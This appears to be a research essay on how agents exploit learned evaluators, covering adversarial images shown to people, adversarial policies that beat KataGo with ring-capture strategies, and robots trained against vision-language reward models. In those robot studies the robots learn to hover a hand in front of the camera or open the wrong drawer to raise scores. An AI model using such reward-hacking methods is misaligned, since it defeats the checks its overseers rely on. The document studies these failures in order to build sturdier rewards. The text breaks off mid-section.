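The illusion breaks as soon as the viewer moves. If the eye moves 5 cm sideways, the near corner shifts in view by about 1 degree and the far one by about half a degree, whereas corners at equal distances would shift equally. Opening the other eye has a similar effect.

An Ames room seen from its peephole produces the same picture as an ordinary room, just as a room with toys pushed under the sofa produces the same picture as a tidy one. A carpenter can build an Ames room without any search, by calculating where every board goes. But the illusion works only if the viewer stays at the peephole, and a wall camera also has a single fixed viewpoint. A second camera across the room would protect against hidden toys better than any amount of further training on pictures from the first.

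### Computed images that sway people

The Ames room fools viewers because they lack information about distance. Two experiments published in 2023 tested whether human vision also has errors like those that gradients expose in neural networks. Both used digital images on screens.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, couldn't compute a gradient through a human brain, so they used an attack-resistant classifier of the kind described earlier as a substitute. They altered photographs to change the classifier's answer, keeping each altered image within a straight-line distance of 30 from the original. That limit is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs. Spread evenly over an image, a change of that size would shift each colour value by about 8% of its range. People recruited online saw each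 image for a fifth of a second, then chose among nine kinds of animal.

About 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the alteration aimed at one particular animal, people chose that animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Alterations of the same size computed from an ordinary classifier had almost no effect, and the same was true of blending in part of a real picture of the target. The results changed little across viewing times from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds. People generally needed changes about twice as large as the trained networks did. Gaziv and colleagues call these short routes from one percept to another "wormholes", and say they don't know whether every image has one nearby.

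These answers may not all have been mistakes. The classifier often added recognizable features of the target animal to the picture, so a person who reports a bird may be describing the altered picture fairly. If someone painted the same features onto a real dog, they would be a disguise, because the animal would still be a dog.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) used smaller changes and found much smaller effects. In their first experiment, 38 people saw an image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a flickering mask, and chose between its true class and the class the attack aimed at. With pixel changes of up to 32 on the 0–255 scale, their error rate was roughly 4 to 9 percentage points higher than when the same pattern was upside down.

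In later experiments, people could look for as long as they liked. They saw two altered versions of one photograph and picked the one that looked more like, for instance, a cat, even if the photograph showed nothing like a cat. With changes of at most 2, 52% of people's choices in one experiment matched the networks' prediction, where guessing would give 50%. A network that hadn't been used to compute the changes selected the predicted version 85.3% of the time. Larger changes influenced people's choices more, but even with changes of 16, people made relatively few errors when asked what a single image showed.

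Veerabadran and colleagues optimized their patterns over random rotations, sizes and positions, much as the makers of the turtle did, so that the effect would hold across different screens and viewing positions. That makes a printed version plausible, but they didn't test one. However, an earlier paper, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that people's agreement with networks on such images dropped to near chance in experiments that controlled for how the images and possible answers were chosen. That paper tested different kinds of images, and Veerabadran and colleagues' 2023 experiments had stricter controls than the work it criticized. Still, the 2023 experiments found only a 2-point shift in a forced choice, a much weaker effect than making someone see a cat.

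### Slow search with a body, fast search without one

The animals show that an exploiter can reach errors in a sophisticated evaluator using only what a body can produce, but they are a poor guide to how many errors a fast search would find. If 10,000 female cuckoos each lay eight eggs a year, selection tests 80,000 eggs a year, most of them nearly identical to earlier ones. A planner that could score 1,000 imagined outcomes per second would score that many in 80 seconds. Selection also can't plan ahead. An orchid lineage is unlikely to pass through a long series of forms that attract fewer insects before reaching one that attracts more, whereas a planner can accept several useless steps if the last one achieves its goal.

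Selection has an advantage over a planner because it tests every candidate on the real evaluator in the real world, whereas a planner's imagined outcomes are only as good as its world model. A cuckoo's hosts also evolve along with its eggs, while a frozen network stays fixed. Biologists notice deceptions that succeed but have nothing to study in lineages that never found one, so we can't use these cases to estimate what share of evaluators a given body could exploit.

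The image experiments were faster than the animal examples. Gaziv and colleagues could produce a batch of 100 altered images within five minutes on one graphics processor. But they set every pixel directly, and their results don't show that a person or robot could produce the same effect on someone in the room by rearranging real objects.

People matter here because developers often fall back on them as evaluators when a network's judgment is in doubt. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* considered having a training process ask people to judge arbitrary situations, but worried that human judgment may also have adversarial examples. For images, the evidence so far suggests that such examples exist but that subtle ones have weak effects. An agent that writes text for its judges doesn't need its output to survive a printer or camera. For agents that must act physically, there is still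 no evidence that an exploiter limited to its own moves can search as fast as Gaziv's search did.

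## Beating trained game players with legal moves

A computer can search for strategies quickly in a game because it can play fast, but the rules limit what it can do on each turn. Researchers have used games to train attackers that may make only legal moves and aim to make another trained player, the victim, lose. They call the resulting way of playing an adversarial policy.

Earlier attacks on game-playing agents mostly altered the images the agents received. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) pointed out that a real attacker usually can't do this. A pedestrian can move to change what a self-driving car's camera records, but can't add noise to the pixels or make a building disappear. A trader can place orders that other traders' programs receive as data, but can't change anyone else's orders.

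### Runners, goalkeepers and wrestlers

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained to play two-player games. In one game, a human-shaped runner has to cross a finish line while a blocker tries to stop it. In another, a kicker takes a penalty against a goalkeeper, and in a third, two wrestlers each try to stay standing longer than the other. The players receive the positions, speeds and contact forces of their own joints, and the positions of their opponent's joints, as numbers rather than pictures. The victims had practised against older versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1,360 million timesteps.

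The researchers froze the victim, making it a fixed part of the attacker's environment, and trained the attacker by reinforcement learning for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% of the victim's own training. The attacker had only black-box access and was rewarded only at the end of each game, based on whether it had won.

The trained blocker won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker, and never stood up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. The goalkeeper also stayed on the ground and won 93% of its games, compared with 80% for a normal goalkeeper, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning*. A wrestler who falls loses at once, so the wrestling attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the attacker won only 62% and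 45% of games, less than normal opponents did.

A limp blocker and one that moved at random each won less than 1% of games against the runner, so the strange postures didn't work merely because they were unfamiliar to the victims.

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the attacking blocker was winning through what the runner observed. They blinded the runner by replacing its information about the blocker's joints with constant values from a typical starting position. The blinded runner beat the attacker in 99% of games, up from 14% when it could see. Against a normal blocker, blinding made the runner worse, and the blocker's share of wins rose from 47% to 78%. So the attacker did little to physically obstruct the runner, which lost because of what it observed of the attacker's body.

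The attacker controlled only 24 of those numbers, compared with the 150,528 values of the image in the linear example. When Gleave and colleagues gave the wrestlers four-legged bodies, which reduced the count to 15, the attack did much worse. They suggest that victims are harder to attack when the attacker controls fewer of their inputs. But *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lim and Soh, 2022) found that trained agents were still vulnerable in simple settings with few inputs and nothing hidden from the agent.

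Retraining the runner against the attacker cut the attacker's wins from 87% to about 10%. A newly trained attacker then beat the retrained runner at least as often as the original attacker had beaten the original runner, but it won by lying where the runner would trip over it. This is close to what a blocker is supposed to do, so the retraining seems to have removed the stranger weakness, at least against this method of attack.

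These victims played worse than people would, and a small change in a running robot's movements can make it fall. The attack might therefore work only on weak players that fall over easily. Some of the same researchers later tested the attack on a program that plays far better than any human.

### A constructed board

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of the same colour that are next to each other along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and when the opponent fills the last one, the group comes off the board. Players may also pass, and the game ends after two passes in a row. The player who controls more of the board wins.

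*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network suggests promising moves and estimates the chance of winning from any position. The part that makes this estimate, the value network, is an evaluator in the sense used here. KataGo uses both outputs to search a tree of possible continuations. Each "visit" adds one position to the tree and estimates its value, and KataGo usually plays the move it has explored most. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like one of Europe's top 100 players with no search, and better than any human with more than 128 visits per move.

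Before training an attacker, members of the team had built by hand a position that KataGo misplayed, in which Black's stones stand in separate columns next to a large white group. Black wins by following a simple rule. If White plays between two columns, Black connects those two, and otherwise Black connects any two. Once all the columns are joined, Black can capture the white group. When KataGo played both sides from this position, it lost 40% of the games as Black. Wang and colleagues suggest that it fails because Black must follow the rule for many moves without a mistake.

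*Trustworthy Machine Learning* raises the objection that such boards never appear in real games. A person who sets up a board by hand is an input-space attacker, whereas KataGo's opponent can place only one stone at a time, and KataGo places stones in between. Wang and colleagues made a similar criticism of another team's experiment, which had made KataGo play badly by adding two well-chosen moves to a board. The altered record implied that KataGo had just chosen a poor move, and anyone able to force its moves could simply make it resign.

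The same objection applies to other methods that search for bad situations directly. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one called MADRID, which finds settings where a trained agent does badly. It doesn't train an opponent, so it needs much less compute than the attack on KataGo. But finding a bad setting doesn't show that an opponent could bring it about from the normal start of a game.

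### Starting from an empty board

Wang and colleagues therefore trained an attacker to play whole games against frozen copies of KataGo. The attacker had grey-box access, meaning that it could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights or gradients. It used tree search to look for its own best moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies. It was a planner with a very good model of its victim, although the model left out KataGo's own search.

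An attacker that loses every game learns little, so it first trained against weak early versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger version whenever it won often enough. Once it could beat the latest version playing without search, the researchers gradually increased KataGo's number of search visits.

The first attacker learned to end the game early. It claimed one corner and scattered stones over territory that KataGo seemed to own. KataGo passed, the attacker passed too, and the scoring rules in use gave KataGo no points for territory that still contained enemy stones. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

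People who play Go usually agree to remove such hopeless stones before counting, but KataGo had trained under the rules used in these games, and the researchers had switched off the options that make it follow human custom. Its value network also misjudged the outcome. In a sample of 250 games, it always put KataGo's chance of winning above 99.5% after KataGo's last move, but KataGo won only three.

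The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost every game. They trained a new attacker against this patched version, and it learned to exploit a different weakness that unpatched KataGo also had. With 4,096 visits per move, well above the superhuman level, unpatched KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. With 10 million visits, which would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

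Training the new attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo, and about a million games compared with KataGo's 57 million. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% as much computing power as KataGo, already won 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. The attacker won these games despite being a weak Go player in general. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and it had a beginner's ranking after more than 2,300 games on a public server.

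### The ring of stones

The new attacker wins by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. Wang and colleagues describe a typical game, in which the attacker plays White:

1. White plays poor moves from the start. Before the tenth move, KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at over 90%, and a strong human player would also have a large advantage.
2. At move 20, White starts building a small group in one quarter of the board. The group looks doomed, and White leaves most of the centre to KataGo.
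3. KataGo's black stones surround the small group and eventually link up with each other, forming a closed ring with white stones inside it.
4. From move 74 onwards, White slowly surrounds the ring from the outside as well, which takes more than a hundred moves. The ring is now caught between white stones on both sides and has few liberties left.
5. KataGo could still save the ring with a simple move, and would then win easily, but it plays elsewhere. White's move 189 makes the capture unavoidable, and the ring is so large that its loss decides the game.

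Someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found the saving move. In games like this one, KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

KataGo's creator, David Wu, has suggested that the network may overcount the liberties of a ring-shaped group. Information about a group may spread through the network from stone to stone, so in a ring it would come back to where it started and the same liberties would be counted again. A ring with three liberties might then seem to have six or nine and look very safe. This is a hypothesis, but Wang and colleagues confirmed that the ring shape matters. On one board, they broke the ring by swapping the colours of two neighbouring stones, without changing the score, any group's liberties or the best next moves. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the original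 and altered boards very differently.

More search only partly corrects the error. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made its losing move after 1,600 visits and let it search again. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But an attacker trained against deeper search learned to set its traps further ahead. On average, the capture came about six moves after KataGo's last chance to win when KataGo used 1,600 visits, and about eight moves after it when KataGo used 10 million. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

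### Other programs and human players

The attacker also beat programs it had never played against, though much less often. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, both set to play at a superhuman level. Even the best human players almost never beat such programs. The attacker still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies, so its predictions were often wrong.

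People exploited the weakness far more reliably. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then playing on the KGS server, a version of KataGo that other people had set up. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, and a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used rings to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

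The difference in results suggests that most strong programs misjudge rings, but that the trained attacker depended on predicting exactly how KataGo would reply. A person who understands the idea can adapt it to whatever the opponent does. The ring doesn't need a particular size or position, so the error is coarse, like a classifier's error about an overturned bus.

### Three attempts at a defence

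From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions with rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning against versions that used a moderate amount of search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against one of these versions, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo trained this way and two defences of their own. First, over nine rounds, they alternated between training KataGo to resist the latest attacker and training the attacker to beat the new KataGo. Second, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, in case the error came from KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small overlapping patches. They trained new attackers against each defended program.

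| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

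In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones. It then needs to capture one stone back, but the rules forbid that move because it would repeat an earlier position.

The defences made attacks more difficult. After the nine rounds, for instance, the separately trained attacker won only 4% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. But programs that resisted known attacks still couldn't handle rings in general. To a human player, the new rings differed only slightly from the old ones and were no harder to defend against. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks aren't the cause, though they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the error. They suspect the cause is self-play, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never encounter the positions that would correct the error.

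One possible remedy is to train against a varied population of opponents. Gleave (2022), in *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning*, found that this didn't prevent adversarial policies in simpler games but did increase the computing power needed to train them. Tseng and colleagues also suggest training against a much larger collection of attacks, because KataGo needed fairly little computing power to learn to resist any fixed attack. Over their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

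A defence that beats one attacker may still lose to others. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports a similar problem with attackers that alter an agent's observations directly. It tested six defences against 432 versions of one attack, and the versions that did the most damage to one defence seldom did the most damage to another. The paper therefore recommends tuning attackers separately against each defence.

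### KataGo's value network as an evaluator

When KataGo's ring of stones is about to be captured, the board is a fooling input for KataGo's value network, which scores the position highly even though it is lost. The attacker reached such boards from an empty board using only legal moves, so they are in the attacker's reachable set.

People still use KataGo to judge positions. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measures the tension in a position using KataGo's predictions of which player will own each point. To check that the measure was stable, the paper varied KataGo's search between 20 and 200 visits, and the results hardly changed. This check is reasonable for a study of ordinary play, but it used games KataGo played against itself, in which rings are very rare, so it couldn't reveal errors that appear only when an opponent steers the game towards them.

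KataGo is a planner that searches for positions its value network scores highly. Over tens of millions of practice games, this search seldom led it into a ring. That is some evidence that a planner won't necessarily run into its evaluator's worst errors just by seeking high scores. But KataGo is also trained on the results of those games, which corrects the errors they uncover, while a frozen reward model gets no such correction.

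The attacker needed KataGo to build the ring, which consists entirely of KataGo's stones. KataGo's replies help determine the board that results from the attacker's moves, and KataGo probably built the ring partly because its value network scored it too highly. A tidying robot wouldn't have this help, because a network that scores a photograph of a room doesn't move the toys. But that network also can't undo the robot's work, whereas KataGo's other moves sometimes broke through the attacker's encirclement by chance.

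A Go stone lands exactly where a player puts it, and the simulated wrestlers' sensors reported joint positions without error. These experiments therefore test whether an agent can reach an evaluator's errors through a limited set of actions, but not whether it could still do so with imprecise movements or a noisy camera. The weakness in Go probably doesn't depend on much precision, though, since people can exploit it with rings of stones in many shapes.

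The amount of practice required is the largest obstacle to applying the result to a physical robot. The attacker played about a million games against a series of KataGo versions, none of which learned from its losses. At ten minutes per room, a single robot would need about 19 years to tidy a room a million times. In simulation, an agent can get that much practice against a frozen reward model, provided the simulator reproduces the errors that matter. A robot might also need much less practice if someone had already found the exploit, as the Go expert learned to build rings from the attacker's games.

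## Robots trained against a learned visual reward

A robot trained against a network that scores camera footage is a more direct test of physical limits than Go, which has no camera between the stones and the program that evaluates them.

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots against a reward model learned from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. One robot was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers then added lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

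From that viewpoint, a hovering hand and a grasping hand looked alike, just as an Ames room looks like an ordinary room from its peephole. This case is an anecdote, so it shows only that training can find such an exploit.

Many robots now train against vision-language models that rate videos of their attempts. Researchers who report trouble with these rewards may be describing different problems. The model may misjudge a rollout (one recorded attempt at a task). A misjudged behaviour that the robot already showed occasionally may become more common with training. Or the robot may learn a new behaviour that only serves to earn a score, as the hovering hand did. To distinguish these problems, researchers have to compare the robot before and after training, and ideally with another robot trained on the true outcome.

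### Misjudged rollouts

*ROBOREWARD* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models as evaluators of robots. Each model received a video and an instruction and rated the robot's final progress from 1 (none) to 5 (complete). The test used 2,831 examples with human-checked ratings. The best general-purpose model, GPT-5 mini, was off by 0.69 points on average.

Lee and colleagues also trained two models for this job. Most robot datasets contain few failures, so they made some by pairing videos of successes with instructions that the robot hadn't carried out, or by cutting the videos short. The larger model, RoboReward 8B, had the lowest average error of all, at 0.67.

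Lee and colleagues describe three rollouts that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained on robot data, scored badly wrong. In the first, the robot slumped beside a drawer's handle and left the drawer closed, but the model gave it 5 out of 5. In the second, the robot opened the drawer but got 2. In the third, the robot was meant to put a toy monkey on a towel but only held it above the towel, and got 5. The model's description of the first video had the gripper closing around the handle and dragging the box. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model fills in a typical sequence of events from partial evidence.

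The monkey above the towel resembles the hovering hand, but there is no sign that the robot had learned to hold it there to raise its score. The model treated an unfinished attempt as finished.

The wording of the instruction also affects the score. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping each video fixed and rewording the instruction without changing its meaning. The researchers used 2,390 videos and 21,673 rewordings, and discarded a rewording if any of three language models detected a change of meaning. They counted how often a model gave the same video a failing score (1 or 2) under one wording and a passing score (4 or 5) under another. When the rewording restated an action as a goal, or a goal as an action, this happened for 61% of videos with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 16% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 11% with RoboReward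 8B. RoboReward's training data came from the same collections of robot videos as the test, which may have helped it.

A robot can't reword its own instruction, so it can't exploit these contradictions directly. But whoever sets up the training picks one wording and usually keeps it, and that choice may determine which failures the robot gets rewarded for. Jeung and colleagues also used models to pick the best of several rollouts. Among models with similar average error, those with more frequent contradictions picked worse rollouts.

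### Average error and the states a policy visits

Lee and colleagues found some support in simulation for judging a reward model by its average error on held-out rollouts. Across three tasks, the accuracy of a reward model correlated strongly (r = 0.83) with the success of the robots trained against it.

A reward model with low average error can still produce a poor robot policy. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this mathematically using regret, which is how much true value the trained policy loses compared with the best available policy. It proves that a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error above zero, there are realistic datasets on which a model has an error that low and still produces a policy with high regret. Similar problems persist when training penalizes the policy for departing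 from its starting point.

Suppose one in 1,000 rollouts in a tidying robot's data contains a trick that fools the reward model. The model gives that rollout a score of 1 when it deserves 0 and scores every other rollout correctly, so its average error is 0.001. If real tidying scores 0.95, a robot that always uses the trick gains 0.05 in score but loses 0.95 in true value.

More generally, if a behaviour makes up a share q of the data and the average error is ε, the error on that behaviour can be as large as ε/q. To guarantee an error below 0.1 on a trick that makes up one in a thousand examples, the average error would have to be below 0.0001. If a behaviour is missing from the data, the average error puts no limit on how badly the model misjudges it.

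A guarantee against such errors needs to hold only within the robot's reachable set. But training takes the robot into parts of that set that the data may barely cover, especially if the data come from expert demonstrations.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, ran a small test of this in which a simulated robot closes a tap. When the arm's position was close to those in expert videos, a vision-language model judged every success and failure correctly. When the arm was far from those positions, the model recognized only 20% of successes and mistook 20% of failures for successes. Early in training, a robot's arm will often be far from the expert positions.

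### Opening the wrong drawer

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test so far of what training does with such errors. The researchers told a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. A rollout succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. If it didn't, and the robot had pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out, the rollout counted as a wrong-object failure. These measurements came from the simulator, which the reward models had no access to.

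The robot started with a policy learned from demonstrations, which succeeded in 17.2% of rollouts and had wrong-object failures in another 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained it by reinforcement learning for 5,040 rollouts per run. Their main reward model was Robometer, which takes the instruction and eight frames of the video and returns a probability of success. They also tested RoboReward 8B and the training recipe Robometer's developers recommend, which adds rewards for progress. As a control, they trained the same policy on the actual opening of the middle drawer. The table gives the changes in percentage points over 512 test rollouts per trained policy.

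| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's recommended recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True drawer opening | +13.9 | +1.6 |

In all five main runs against Robometer, both successes and wrong-object failures increased. A developer who monitored only the success rate would have thought training was going well. The control used the same robot, cabinet and training method, so the extra wrong-object failures must come from the reward.

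The robot exploits the reward model without tampering with the camera. It opens the wrong drawer in plain view, and the model accepts it as the right one. When Luo and colleagues rescored the same videos with the instruction "open the top drawer", Robometer still gave higher scores to rollouts that opened the middle one. With "pick up the cup", its scores fell almost to zero. Robometer evidently distinguishes between kinds of task but not between the drawers an instruction might name. RoboReward 8B made the same mistake, even though Lee and colleagues had trained it on videos paired with the wrong instructions.

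### Why the wrong drawer became more common

Before training, Robometer gave successes a slightly higher average score than wrong-object failures. We can work out the average for all other failures from the figures Luo and colleagues report.

| Outcome before training | Share of rollouts | Average score | Difference from overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.64 | +0.32 |
| Wrong-object failure | 14% | 0.61 | +0.29 |
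| Other failure | 69% | about 0.18 | about −0.14 |

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for departing from the starting policy. In that case, theory gives the ideal result of training exactly:

new probability of a rollout ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. When β is large, the relative change in each outcome's share is roughly the difference between its score and the average score, divided by β. Successes and wrong-object failures therefore grow at nearly the same rate, and both replace the low-scoring failures in which the robot opens little or nothing.

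This changes how the fourth condition for exploiting an evaluator applies to a robot that is still learning. An agent able to open either drawer at will would choose the middle one, which scores 0.64, over the wrong one, which scores 0.61. But this robot seldom managed to open the middle drawer, so opening the wrong one only had to score higher than what the robot would otherwise have done.

The usual test of a reward model hides how poorly Robometer distinguishes successes from wrong-object failures. Robometer scored the success higher in 85% of comparisons between a random success and a random failure, but in only 54% when the failure was a wrong-object failure, barely better than chance. The overall figure was high because most failures were easy to tell from successes.

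Luo and colleagues reweighted the initial rollouts by the formula, choosing β to match the rise in score from training. This predicted increases of 9.7 points in successes and 7.2 in wrong-object failures. The measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. Reweighting only changes the frequency of behaviour the robot already showed, so training seems to have produced most of the extra wrong-object failures by amplifying an existing mistake.

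They found little sign of anything stranger. In a related study that started from a different policy, they collected 20,992 rollouts from policies at various stages of training. Of the 256 that Robometer scored highest, 156 were wrong-object failures and 100 were successes, so an agent that picked the highest-scoring of many attempts would have opened the wrong drawer more often than the right one. None of the 256 was any other kind of failure, the category that would have included a trick like the hovering hand. The training was fairly gentle, though, and a longer or more aggressive search might find other exploits.

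### When the score rises and success falls

In other experiments, Luo and colleagues trained a much simpler policy that chose among 24 fixed noise patterns, each of which steered an otherwise unchanged robot policy differently. This simpler policy could settle on the few highest-scoring patterns, and the results were worse. In one drawer run, the average Robometer score rose from 0.30 to 0.79, while successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. The same kind of policy trained on the true outcome succeeded 54 times.

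The series had 29 settings, covering two tasks, two reward models and two training algorithms. The other task was to stack a red cube on a wooden block beside a decoy cube, and the other reward model, LIV, compared the last frame with the instruction. Judging by the published margins of error, the score clearly rose in 26 settings. Success didn't clearly rise in 18 of these, including eight where it clearly fell. Each result rests on only 32 or 64 test rollouts, so the tests could have missed some smaller changes.

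Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of the 29 settings. These included all five drawer runs with Robometer but none of the six with LIV, so the amount of exploitation depends heavily on the combination of task and reward model.

Stacking also gave the clearest evidence that small details of a scene can decide the outcome. With the full policy, the robot at first chose a cube mainly by its position, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from one of the two positions, whichever cube stood there. Training raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% when a decoy of nearly the same red stood in the favoured position, and eliminated them when the two cubes swapped places. Luo and colleagues had predicted both results from the initial rollouts, using the rule that a wrong behaviour will spread if it scores higher than the behaviour it would replace, here a correct stack. The rule held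 in all nine studies where they applied it, and they had made seven of the predictions before training.

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) report a starker failure in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*. They trained a simulated robot to fit a nut onto a peg, using only a vision-language model's assessment of whether it had succeeded. In five runs, the reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. On such tasks, the model often labeled an attempt successful when the robot had only picked up the object.

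As with the hovering hand, the score no longer had any relation to success at the task. But here the robot probably didn't need to learn a deceptive behavior. Every genuine attempt includes a stage where the robot holds the nut and hasn't yet placed it, and the robot could stop there and collect the full reward.

### Repairing the reward

Gumbsch and colleagues tried to fix the model by rewording its instruction. They made many clips of unfinished attempts by cutting three expert demonstrations short at each successive frame. A second vision-language model proposed new wordings, and they kept a wording if it improved the first model's verdicts on these clips. They weighted false reports of success about a hundred times as heavily as missed successes.

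In a can-moving task, the model judged 26.1% of unfinished clips to be successes when given the original instruction. The best new wording reduced this to zero, but the model then recognized only 68.8% of real successes, down from 100%. Some wordings worked for odd reasons, such as one that called a blue stick red, apparently because the model perceived it as red. Robots trained with the new wordings did better on most tasks, and on one they came close to robots trained on the true outcome.

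However, the zero comes from the same clips that Gumbsch and colleagues used to choose the wording, and those clips show only an expert on the way to success. They can show whether the model passes a half-finished attempt, but they contain nothing like a hand held in front of the camera.

Luo and colleagues corrected the images instead. After each rollout, they copied the state of the simulation, returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its starting place, and rendered the frames again. An upper drawer that the robot had opened now appeared untouched, so opening it earned no reward. Training on these scores raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on the true outcome. In stacking, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%.

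A cruder rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm, reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512 rollouts. The initial policy had nudged another drawer at least that far in 85 of its 88 successful rollouts, so the rule denied reward to nearly all of them.

### What changes on a physical robot

The repair by re-rendering requires a simulator, because nobody can close a real drawer after the fact without also changing what the robot did. Luo and colleagues also relied on the simulator's exact measurements to notice the wrong-object failures. On hardware, a person would have to watch the videos. Luo and colleagues' rule for predicting exploitation requires only one such pass, over 120 to 512 rollouts of the untrained policy.

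The simulation-trained policies were also run on a physical arm, with a real cabinet built to the same dimensions, to test whether the exploit works outside simulation. In 120 trials each, the initial policy opened the wrong drawer 10 times, the policies trained against Robometer 29 times, and those trained on the true outcome 12 times. The error rate was 14 percentage points higher for the Robometer policies than for those trained on the true outcome, with a margin of error from about 4 to 25 points. Policies trained on re-rendered images opened the wrong drawer 13 times.

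Sensor noise, friction and imprecise movement therefore didn't prevent the exploit. The robot only had to pull a handle, whereas an outsider's printed patch has to keep its pattern through the camera to confuse a robot's vision. Robometer also made the same mistake on real images. On video of the initial policy, its scores averaged 0.59 for the 10 wrong-object failures and 0.34 for the 13 successes. Its scores for other failures were more accurate than in simulation, averaging 0.01, but by the rule above this only makes the wrong drawer more attractive by comparison.

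These policies had learned the exploit in simulation, so the trials don't show whether a robot would find it by practising on hardware. Lee and colleagues did train a physical arm, for 6,000 steps per task, or at least 86 attempts. They compared rewards from a person, RoboReward 8B and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, and tested each policy 20 times. On the monkey task, success rose from 5% to 75% with the person's rewards, 50% with RoboReward and 10% with Gemini. On a drawer task, it rose from 10% to 90%, 80% and 45% respectively. Gumbsch and colleagues trained a physical arm to put a lid on a pot, and after about 100 attempts their reworded instruction gave a success rate 20% higher than the original.

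In both experiments, robots trained with worse evaluators performed worse. Success rates alone don't show whether the remaining failures were exploits or ordinary misses, and a hundred attempts give a robot little opportunity to search for exploits.

A robot's slow practice would protect an evaluator from exploits as hard to find as the attack on KataGo. Opening the wrong drawer is a much easier exploit to find, because the robot was already doing it in one attempt out of seven. At a minute per attempt, a single arm could complete the 5,040 attempts of a training run in three and a half days.

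## Text generators whose output is the evaluator's whole input

A reward model that scores a chatbot's answer receives the user's prompt and the exact text the chatbot wrote, with no camera blur or imprecise robot arm movement to alter it. A computer can also generate and score thousands of answers in the minute a robot needs for one attempt.

### Why every string is reachable

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then draws one. In the terms used earlier, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, the horizon is the maximum length, and the observation function O hands the finished text to the evaluator unchanged. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable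 Objectives*, write the probability of a whole text y, given a prompt x, as a product over its T tokens:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_(T−1))
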